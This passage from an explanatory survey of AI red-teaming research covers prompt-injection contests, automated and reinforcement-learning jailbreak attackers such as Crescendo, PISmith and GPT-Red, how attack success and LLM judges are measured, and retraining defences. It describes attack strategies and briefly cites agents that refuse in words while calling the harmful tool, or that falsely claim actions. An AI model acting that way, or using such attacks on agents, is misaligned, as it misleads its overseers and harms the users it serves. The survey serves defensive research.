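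Some entrants probably brought attacks that had already worked, or sent many shortened versions of a successful one. That is a more likely explanation than the classifier making the agent so much easier to attack. The two percentages come from different mixes of people and attempts, so the difference between them doesn't measure how well the defence works.

Contests are better evidence of what skilled and motivated people can achieve. They do not show how often real agents come to harm. If an agent reads $n$ outside documents a day, a share $f$ of them contain an attack, and a share $r$ of those attacks succeed, the expected number of successes per day is

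$$E = n f r.$$

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails a day and attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, the contest's figure for Opus 4.5. The agent will fail about once every 20 days if one email in 1,000 contains an attack, or about once every five and a half years if one in 100,000 does. A contest doesn't measure the share of emails that contain attacks, because every attempt in it is an attack.

It also gives only a rough estimate of $r$. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because entrants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Real attackers would rarely know so much, and deployed agents often have filters that were switched off for the contest. But the average also includes beginners' failures, so an expert's success rate could well be higher than the published one.

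### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran an automated search on 29 of their contest's combinations of scenario, model and defence. A language model repeatedly rewrote promising injections, with up to 800 queries per combination. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29.

The experiment compares a single run of one search program with a crowd, usually of fewer than 500 people per combination. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, about two combinations more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the program considerably, because its results varied a lot between runs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using many different attackers than for preferring people. The researchers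 also noticed no completely new strategy among the program's attacks, although they looked only briefly.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges at Crucible, a training site run by the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks. They may have been more skilled than the rest, or may have automated mainly the challenges that suited automation, so the gap could overstate how much automation would help a given user.

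None of these studies gives the full cost of both human and automated red-teaming. Li and colleagues say human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks they used. Their testers needed an average of 13 to 17 minutes per successful attack on HarmBench, depending on the defence. Prize money came to about \$2.80 per violation in the spring 2025 contest and \$4.60 per success in the contest with the concealment rule, excluding entrants' unpaid time and the cost of running the models. Replaying recorded attacks is much cheaper. Zou and colleagues put the cost of running the models for their transfer experiments at around \$1,000.

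A contest can also ask entrants to submit programs. Jain and colleagues drew on one held in March and April 2026, in which entrants submitted 21 automated attackers and 20 automated defenders, all using the same small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. The ideas still come from many people, but organisers can run every attacker against every defender equally often. That would remove the uneven effort that makes success rates in the other contests hard to compare, though entrants could not change tactics themselves during an attack.

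## Studies of how attack success is judged and counted

Automated tests can give every attack the same effort, but they often count success so differently that their results are still hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an earlier study that reported attack success rates on Llama 2 of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, while GCG searches for a string of symbols to add to a request.

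GCG got one reply per objective. Generation Exploitation got eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model passed the most promising one to the judge. A request with a 1% chance of working on each independent try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the two methods' success figures measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. With one reply per objective, the ASR stayed near 20% under almost every setting. The share of objectives achieved at least once in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. The randomness raised many objectives from almost no chance of success to a small one, and repeated sampling made at least one success more likely. In another experiment, they sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and 83% of them worked at least once. The best of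 17 jailbreaks in a separate study reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although with a different judge. A new attack that gets many tries should therefore have to do better than repeating a plain request.

Many of those 160 requests were also fairly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Sensible answers to the other nine still raise the ASR.

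They conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if both tests accurately measure the same quantity. The budget, the objectives and the counting rule determine that quantity, and the accuracy depends largely on the judge.

### Five attacks under the same rules

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to find out how much of an attack's reported success comes from its budget and judge. The framework splits each attack into five interchangeable parts:

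- The strategy is the overall plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- The prompt generator writes each message.
- The prompt refiner rewrites a message that failed.
- The flow control decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.
- The evaluation function is the judge.

They rebuilt Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-In-The-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming in this form and ran them on 159 HarmBench behaviours. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attack messages, and GPT-4o was the judge.

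Each attack ran with two budgets. The larger one allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, with ten strategies for X-Teaming and five starting points for ActorBreaker. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, a single plan and no restarts. Conversations had at most five turns under both budgets. The table gives the ASRs on GPT-5, first with each attack's own judge and then counting only successes that three judges accepted.

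| Attack | Own judge, 50 exchanges | Own judge, 10 exchanges | Three judges, 50 exchanges | Three judges, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the final column. It gains little from a larger budget, whereas Chain of Attack relies on backtracking and retrying, and loses 35 points when limited to ten exchanges. Foot-In-The-Door hardly depends on the budget, but most of its successes no longer count when two other judges must also accept them.

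The three judges are the same model with different instructions. Chain of Attack's judge accepts a reply that opens with a refusal and then offers something on the subject. Foot-In-The-Door's judge requires specific harmful details but ignores any warnings around them. The third scores replies from 1 to 5, with 5 for a reply that carries out the request completely. On the Foot-In-The-Door attack, its own judge accepted more than twice as many results as Chain of Attack's judge did, although the two mostly gave similar rates on the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge developed alongside an attack can become too well fitted to it.

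The controls may be unfair to some attacks. Foot-In-The-Door normally builds up to its objective over twelve requests, so five turns may be too few. An attack that stops as soon as its own lenient judge counts a reply as a success also never tries for the more harmful reply that the other judges require. If its own judge had been stricter, it might have continued and succeeded.

X-Teaming's lead over Crescendo in the last column is also uncertain. It succeeded on about 40 behaviours to Crescendo's 29, and a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten if the two attacks were equally good. Crescendo led on the other three models, so the results don't establish which attack is better in general. But they show that the rankings in the original papers depended heavily on how much searching each attack could do and which judge scored it.

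### Which part of an attack matters most

Zhang and colleagues next replaced Crescendo's parts one at a time with their equivalents from other attacks, using GPT-4o as the target and up to 20 exchanges. Changing the prompt generator made the most difference, and every replacement lowered the ASR. Changing the refiner or the flow control had moderate effects. The two attacks that write each message during the conversation, Crescendo and X-Teaming, had the highest ASRs, perhaps because they make better use of the target's replies.

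They kept the best part at each step, which gave them Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refiner and flow control. This combination, CrescendoX, beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 models. Plain Crescendo did best on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPT-5, CrescendoX reached 38.7%, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. These figures come from the 1-to-5 judge alone.

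CrescendoX's success suggests that the findings apply beyond GPT-4o, but Zhang and colleagues compared the parts only on that model. They also swapped the parts in a fixed order, so they would have missed a refiner that works well only with a different generator.

Another experiment compared two ways of using restarts. Crescendo's generator repeated the same strategy and relied on random variation in its wording, while X-Teaming's used a new strategy for each run. Their ASRs were similar after 15 runs, but Crescendo's generator got most of its successes in the first few runs, which the final ASR does not show.

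### Measuring how soon an attack succeeds

Talokar and colleagues developed a measure of speed for STING, their multi-turn attack on agents. It is based on survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, but it counts the strategies the attacker has tried instead of time.

For an objective $H$, let $S_H$ be the number of the first strategy that succeeds, or infinity if none ever does. The discovery function is the chance of success by strategy $s$:

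$$\mathrm{Dis}(s) = \Pr(S_H \le s).$$

Testing stops at a limit $S_{\max}$, which was five or ten in the experiments. If an objective has not succeeded by then, the tester knows only that $S_H$ is greater than $S_{\max}$. A later strategy might have worked, or none might ever work. Statisticians call such a result censored. The tester cannot calculate the average of $S_H$ when some results are censored, but can still plot $\mathrm{Dis}(s)$ up to the limit.

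Talokar and colleagues summarise the curve by adding up its values, and call the result the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD):

$$\mathrm{RMJD}(S_{\max}) = \sum_{s=1}^{S_{\max}} \mathrm{Dis}(s).$$

An objective that first succeeds on strategy $k$ counts as a success at every step from $k$ to $S_{\max}$, so it contributes $S_{\max}-k+1$. An objective that never succeeds contributes 0. RMJD is the average of these contributions, so an early success raises it more than a late one.

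Suppose that two agents each face up to five strategies per objective. Both end with an ASR of 50%.

| Agent | Dis(1) | Dis(2) | Dis(3) | Dis(4) | Dis(5) | RMJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.33 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With 100 objectives, agent A fails on 40 at the first strategy, 5 more at the second, 3 at the third and 2 at the fourth. Weighting each failure from 5 points at the first strategy down to 2 at the fourth gives $40\times5 + 5\times4 + 3\times3 + 2\times2 = 233$, or 2.33 per objective. Agent B fails on 10 at each of the five strategies, which gives $10\times(5+4+3+2+1) = 150$, or 1.50 per objective.

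RMJD therefore rates agent A as easier to break, which is right if attackers have little time. It may be wrong for patient attackers. The chance that strategy $s$ breaks an objective that has survived so far, known as the hazard, is

$$h(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Dis}(s)-\mathrm{Dis}(s-1)}{1-\mathrm{Dis}(s-1)}.$$

Agent A's hazard falls from 40% at the first strategy to 8%, 5%, 4% and then 0%, while agent B's rises from 10% to 17%. More testing would probably find few new failures in agent A but many more in agent B, so B could be the weaker of the two if the limit were 20 strategies. Publishing the whole curve lets readers see this.

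To estimate the curve from data, Talokar and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier estimator. If $n_k$ objectives are still under test before strategy $k$, and $d_k$ of them succeed with it, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Dis}}(s) = 1-\prod_{k\le s}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right).$$

When every run continues until it succeeds or reaches the limit, the estimator gives the same result as counting successes. For agent B after two strategies, that is $1-\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{80}{90} = 0.20$. The estimator is more useful when runs end early. If 40 of agent B's runs crashed after the first strategy, and the second then succeeded on 5 of the 50 objectives left, a simple count would give 15%. The estimator gives $1-0.9\times0.9$, or 19%, assuming the crashed runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the others.

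RMJD values are comparable only if they are calculated with the same limit. The measure also treats all strategies as requiring equal effort, although one of STING's may end after a few turns and another may use all ten.

### How judge errors change a success rate

A judge can miss a real success or accept a failed attack. Let TPR be the share of real successes that it accepts, FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, and $\alpha$ the true success rate. With one reply per objective, the expected ASR is

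$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is equally accurate on two models but produces expected ASRs 14 points apart. Attacks on both models truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. On the first model, it labels 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 60%. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%.

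If people label a sample of the replies, a tester can estimate the two error rates and rearrange the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the first model, this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)$, which is the correct 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on these error rates, with a confidence interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that testers need a good reason to use the same error rates for several models. In the example, applying the first model's error rates to the second would turn its 46% into 27%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

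False acceptances matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and only 2% of failures, the expected ASR is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false.

Judge errors matter more when an attack is repeated many times. If the judge wrongly counts 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 5% after 50 failed attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. An attack that makes many attempts can therefore appear to succeed without getting any harmful replies.

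*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges against human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did only slightly better than guessing. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the request, had the highest attack success rate before correction for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

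Those accuracy figures come mainly from difficult cases, so they do not apply to replies in general. People labelled only the replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that the four judges would otherwise have faced. The correction multiplies the ASR by the share of accepted replies that were actually harmful, so it removes false successes but does not add back real successes the judge missed. The size of the problem in this sample is also unclear, because the published counts of harmful and harmless replies do not match the percentages beside them.

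The same study found that agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. On several behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge could be right as little as 17% of the time. The three-judge rule in MT-JailBench makes its rankings less dependent on one set of instructions, but the judges use the same model and could make the same mistakes.

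Talokar and colleagues had people check STING's judges on conversations in seven languages. They report the judges' precision (the share of their positive verdicts that were correct) and recall (the share of real cases they found).

| Judge | Samples checked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal detector | 570 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Phase-completion checker | 260 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

A STING attack has three or four phases on average and succeeds only if the checker accepts them all. If 1% of accepted phases were really incomplete, and the errors were independent, about 97% of successful three-phase attacks would really have completed all three phases. When the checker fails to recognize a completed phase, the attacker usually needs only another turn. These judges therefore seem accurate enough that their errors probably don't explain the differences between languages. But judges can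 agree closely with people even if their instructions describe the wrong thing to look for.

### Harmful replies and harmful effects

STING's phase-completion checker reads only the conversation text and is instructed to accept a file path or a confirmation as proof that the agent acted. An agent that claimed to have deleted the owner's photos without calling the deletion tool would probably pass. AgentHarm's rubrics cover the tool calls and would catch the false claim, as would a state check.

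In Talokar and colleagues' experiments, STING's ASR and AgentHarm's harm score had a correlation of 0.96, but they can still lead to different conclusions. In English, the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering had a lower harm score than the ordinary version (65.2% vs. 72.8%) but a slightly higher ASR (87.5% vs. 85.2%). The ASR difference is well within the margin of error. Reasoning therefore appears to make the agent safer by harm score but not by ASR.

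A judge that reads only the text makes the opposite mistake when an agent refuses in words and acts anyway, as Chen and colleagues saw on their platform. *Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of a model that declines to explain how to access patient records but calls the tool that retrieves them. It also cites a browser agent built on GPT-4o that attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded them, although the model refused the same requests in chat. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), open-weight models declined harmful requests only after issuing a call to look up the material.

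*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat and tool use with 2,304 prompts and five models. The models made the tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. Four of the five had a weaker internal refusal signal when they chose an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, so its weakening can't fully explain them. A developer who estimated an agent's ASR from chat refusals would underestimate it.

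Even a judge that catches every harmful reply may overstate what an attacker could do with the output. For example, the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* and HarmBench's classifier can both count malicious code as harmful even when the code is broken.

### Rare failures and severe actions

An ASR of 0% can come from a safe agent or from a short test. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

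$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In Jain and colleagues' control, attackers who could not see earlier rounds never succeeded in 36 runs, but their true success rate could still have been as high as 8%. A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a success to show with the same confidence that attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 runs.

Bootstrapping, another common method, gives a misleading answer here. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results, so if there were no successes, every new sample also has none and the interval has no width. Talokar and colleagues use bootstrapping for most of their margins, and some of their entries for Prompt Guard's effect on harmless tasks are simply 0. The filter changed nothing in those tests, but it could still block harmless requests occasionally.

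Testers can also overestimate how many independent results they have. With GPT-5.1 set to high reasoning effort, STING's attack success rate in English was 44.2%, plus or minus 7.4 points. That is the margin for 176 independent prompts, but the prompts are four versions of each of 44 behaviours. If all four versions of a behaviour always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 15 points. The true margin is probably between the two.

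Averages across goals cause a different problem. Suppose that a tester attacks two email agents 25 times with each of four planted instructions:

| Attacker's goal | Successes, agent A | Successes, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mark an email as read | 8 | 6 |
| Add an advertisement to a summary | 7 | 5 |
| Forward a newsletter | 5 | 4 |
| Delete the last copy of the user's photos | 0 | 5 |
| ASR over all 100 runs | 20% | 20% |

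The two agents have the same overall ASR, but agent B destroyed the photos in one run out of five. For this reason, NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, suggests analysing the results for each task as well as the average. A tester could instead weight the goals by severity, but separate results let readers decide for themselves how many unwanted advertisements are as bad as one lost photo collection, which they may disagree about.

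The results don't show that Agent A is safe on the last goal either. With no successful attacks in 25 runs, its true attack success rate could be as high as 11%. A tester with a limited number of runs should use more than an equal share of them on the most severe goals.

### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a test measures before choosing the objectives and the judge, and reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. Together with the problems above, this suggests that readers can interpret an ASR only if the report states:

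- the objectives, how the testers selected them, and why achieving them would be harmful
- the exact target, including its settings, tools, filters and memory
- the attacker model and its budget of turns, retries, restarts and strategies, including any refusals it can delete
- whether the ASR is a share of attempts or of objectives achieved at least once, ideally with the discovery curve
- what the judge reads, and whether it looks for compliance, harmful content or a change in the environment
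- how often the judge agrees with people on each target and attack, and in which direction it errs
- the number of independent objectives and runs, with a confidence interval
- the results for each kind of goal, with severe actions listed separately

MT-JailBench makes much of this available for its X-Teaming result on GPT-5. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attack messages, with at most five turns, ten exchanges and one strategy per objective. The attack succeeded on 25.2% of 159 HarmBench behaviours, as judged by GPT-4o using three sets of instructions. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 32% if the behaviours are treated as independent, and it reflects only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of them. Without human labels for a sample of GPT-5's replies, readers can't tell how many of the roughly 40 recorded successes were real, or how many real successes the judges rejected.

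## Experiments in retraining models on the attacks found

Developers also use successful attacks as training data, in the hope that the next version of a model will resist them. The loop has four steps:

1. A human or automated attacker attacks the target.
2. The developer keeps the attacks that succeed.
3. The developer trains the model to respond well to them, usually mixing in ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.
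4. Testers try attacks on the retrained model that were not in its training data.

The last step matters because a model can learn to resist particular attacks without becoming much safer. Suppose a hotel agent trains on a thousand planted reviews claiming that the user's booking is already complete. It may learn to ignore that claim but still obey a review disguised as an entry in the company's task list. It may also learn to stop work whenever a review looks odd, which would block the attacks but leave it unable to book hotels. A retraining experiment therefore has to measure resistance both to attacks like those in training and to new ones, as well as performance on ordinary tasks. The two levels of resistance can differ widely. Circuit breakers, for instance, stopped most unfamiliar single-turn attacks but let through about half of the Crescendo attacks.

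### Training on multi-turn conversations

An obvious response to that gap is to train on whole conversations. X-Teaming introduced XGuard-Train, which contains 30,000 multi-turn jailbreak conversations based on harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating multi-turn attacks, describes how to build a model called X-Guard by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 of these conversations and 10,000 examples from Tulu-Mix, a collection of general instructions and answers. The general examples presumably help keep the model from refusing too much.

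*TRACE* also describes Red-Queen-Guard, which starts from the same Llama model but is trained on 11,200 pairs of replies. A much larger Llama model wrote the safe reply in each pair, and the training teaches the target to prefer it to the other.

Training on conversations can teach a model when to stop helping, which is hard to learn from single prompts. For example, the kettle shop's chatbot should list its current kettles on the second turn but decline to fill in the row for the unreleased kettle on the fourth. If all its long training conversations ended in refusals, it might learn to refuse even harmless requests in long conversations. Testers would need long, harmless conversations to detect this, because a test of general knowledge wouldn't reveal it.

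Multi-turn training also doesn't guarantee much protection against a persistent attacker. With enough plans to try, X-Teaming succeeded on almost every objective against another Llama model trained this way.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Retraining an agent can take thousands of working injections, and a search that starts again for each task is too expensive at that scale. Reinforcement learning instead trains one attacker model across many tasks. For each task, the attacker writes a group of injections, and a program plants each one and checks whether it works. If $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each injection gets the score

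$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training then makes injections with positive scores more likely. If one injection in ten works, it scores 3 and the others score about −0.33. If all ten fail, the group teaches the attacker nothing.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that this method of training an attacker works badly against strong defences. The attacker overfits to its few early successes, its output becomes repetitive, and it stops exploring before it finds an approach that works widely. PISmith therefore rewards more varied word choice when variety falls too low, and gives rare successes up to about five times the usual weight. RL-Hammer, an earlier method, trains the attacker against an undefended and a defended model together, so that at least some attacks succeed from the start.

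In tests on 13 benchmarks, PISmith had a higher attack success rate than seven other methods, including RL-Hammer. Yin and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot resist such attacks without losing much of their usefulness.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more successful attacker also produces better training data. They ran two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn, an agent benchmark. They then retrained two small open-weight models on each attacker's attacks, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it acts for itself and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal.

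The test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks that were not in the training data. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates the markers between messages. The other two were adaptive searches with up to about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the highest ASR among the three attacks and the share of 97 ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack. Before retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of those tasks and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2%.

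| Model and training method | ASR, RL-Hammer data | ASR, PISmith data | Tasks completed, RL-Hammer data | Tasks completed, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

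Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning, however, attackers hijacked the model trained on PISmith's collection on 19 of the 40 pairs, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's on 11.

A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally robust. PISmith's data also gave a weaker defence in two of the other three settings, but all three differences were only one or two pairs. The model that attackers hijacked less often also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53 compared with 59, so some of its resistance may come from doing less. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer model, but it doesn't show that larger collections tend to make models less safe.

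He and colleagues chose the 40 pairs because simple static attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo either.

The training method mattered more than the choice of collection. Supervised training gave lower attack success rates in every comparison, but afterward Llama completed only about 16% of its ordinary tasks. A likely reason is that a model trained on recorded actions does not learn what to do once it departs from them.

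Reinforcement learning may have done little to protect Llama. Before retraining, the stronger of the two searches hijacked it on 17.5% of the same pairs, less than the 25.0% and 27.5% in the table. The table's figures could come from ChatInject, however, which succeeded on 30.5% of a larger set of pairs against the original model.

### Rewordings and new techniques

He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it on other tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker raised its variety score by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already described automated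 red-teamers that repeat known strategies, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried to fix this.

To count techniques instead of wordings, a language model first explains how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Another model converts each explanation into a list of numbers, which becomes a column of the matrix $X$. The program then looks for 32 recurring components, the columns of $D$, by solving

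$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\; \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when combinations of the components reproduce the explanations well. $\Gamma$ holds the weights in those combinations, and the second term pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few components. When a new injection arrives, a language model gives it a rating $E$, from 0 to 1, for how fully the known components explain it.

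If an attacker keeps discovering techniques, its components should explain unfamiliar attacks better and better. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's components levelled off at a rating of about 0.20 for ChatInject attacks, and PISmith's stagnated or got worse after the early stages. He and colleagues built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which reached about 0.60. Besides the usual reward for success, it earns

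$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{success}\times(1-E).$$

A working injection gets 0.1 when $E=0.9$ and 0.8 when $E=0.2$. A failed injection gets nothing, however original it is. The program rebuilds the components every 25 training steps, so a new technique soon stops getting the extra reward.

Retraining on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in all four settings. With reinforcement learning, the rate was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised training it was 2.5% and 5.0%. But PIPETTE-Red also produced the largest collection for each model, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so the improvement could come from quantity as well as variety. He et al. acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling, and that nobody has checked their rating model against human judgments.

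Cutting every collection to the same size would separate the effect of covering more techniques from the effect of having more training data. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that earlier work on jailbreaks has done this and found that covering more techniques improves resistance to unseen attacks. It also cites a prompt-injection experiment in which adding attacks based on only two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

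Gaps can also depend on where an attack appears. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted. A test limited to tool results would have shown only the improvement.

### Keeping the agent useful

The other half of PIPETTE changes how the agent trains. Before acting, the agent writes out two checks: whether the latest tool result contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Training also gives a separate score to each token $y$ the agent writes:

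$$r(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y\mid \text{told to follow it})}.$$

In the hotel example, tokens that book the London hotel would score above zero and tokens that book the expensive Paris hotel would score below zero. With a single reward for the whole run, an agent that booked the Paris hotel would get the same score as one that ignored the attack but gave up before booking anything. The developer can compute the per-token scores only in training, where it knows which text is the injection.

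After retraining with the complete method, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Across 420 pairs, ChatInject's success rate fell from 46.2% to 1.4%. The agent had not simply learned to stop when it met an injection, because the share of user tasks it completed under that attack rose from 31.9% to 58.1% over the same pairs.

Retraining also made larger models more resistant to the attacks. On the 40 difficult pairs, it reduced the stronger search's success rate from 92.5% to 10.0% against gpt-oss-20b and from 70.0% to 5.0% against Qwen3.6-27B. However, the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed during the attacks also fell, from 97.5% to 90.0%.

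These searches used a four-billion-parameter attacker model with no instructions about PIPETTE, so a better-informed attacker might do much better. He and colleagues also ran the loop only once, so they could not have found weaknesses that the retraining created.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI runs the loop continuously, training the attacker and the defenders at the same time. It had already used reinforcement learning to find exploits in its browser agent, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, present a much larger attacker, which they trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a recent production model. One round of this self-play goes as follows:

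1. The program chooses a task, a defender model, an attacker's goal and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final attack. The program rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach.
3. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
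4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task. Both models then update.

As the defender learns to resist one technique, GPT-Red has to find another. In early runs with a single defender, it still often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team trained it against many models with different weaknesses. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem that this addresses, which is that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly against models not used in their training.

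OpenAI recreated the contest in which attacks had to stay hidden from the user, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), its attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and ran its own tests of the resulting model, partly with attacks from outside the company. In the table, a direct prompt injection is a message that tries to override instructions from the developer or the system.

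| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Difference from the training attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Same attacker | 0.05% succeeded |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the recreated contest | Different scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks in datasets kept out of training | Stronger attacks or different tasks, including coding | The model resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |
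| Recorded human attacks from the contest | Different attackers | None succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

The 0.05% figure comes from the attacker that supplied the training data, so it is the least informative about new attacks. The third row is a harder test because Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They say grading errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests, but many of the remaining failures could still be real. The human attacks came from a different source, but they were recorded, so they could not adapt to GPT-5.6. A test with an independent adaptive attacker would show more about how well the resistance carries over to new attacks.

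GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways besides this training, so a smaller experiment gives better evidence that self-play itself helps. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned during training. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct prompt injections that were not in its training data.

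OpenAI says that the training did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities and that it tested for unnecessary refusals, but its announcement gives no figures for either. GPT-Red also had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on prompt injections, so its results are much better evidence about prompt injections than about attacks like Crescendo.

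## Tests by developers and public institutes, and incidents during those tests

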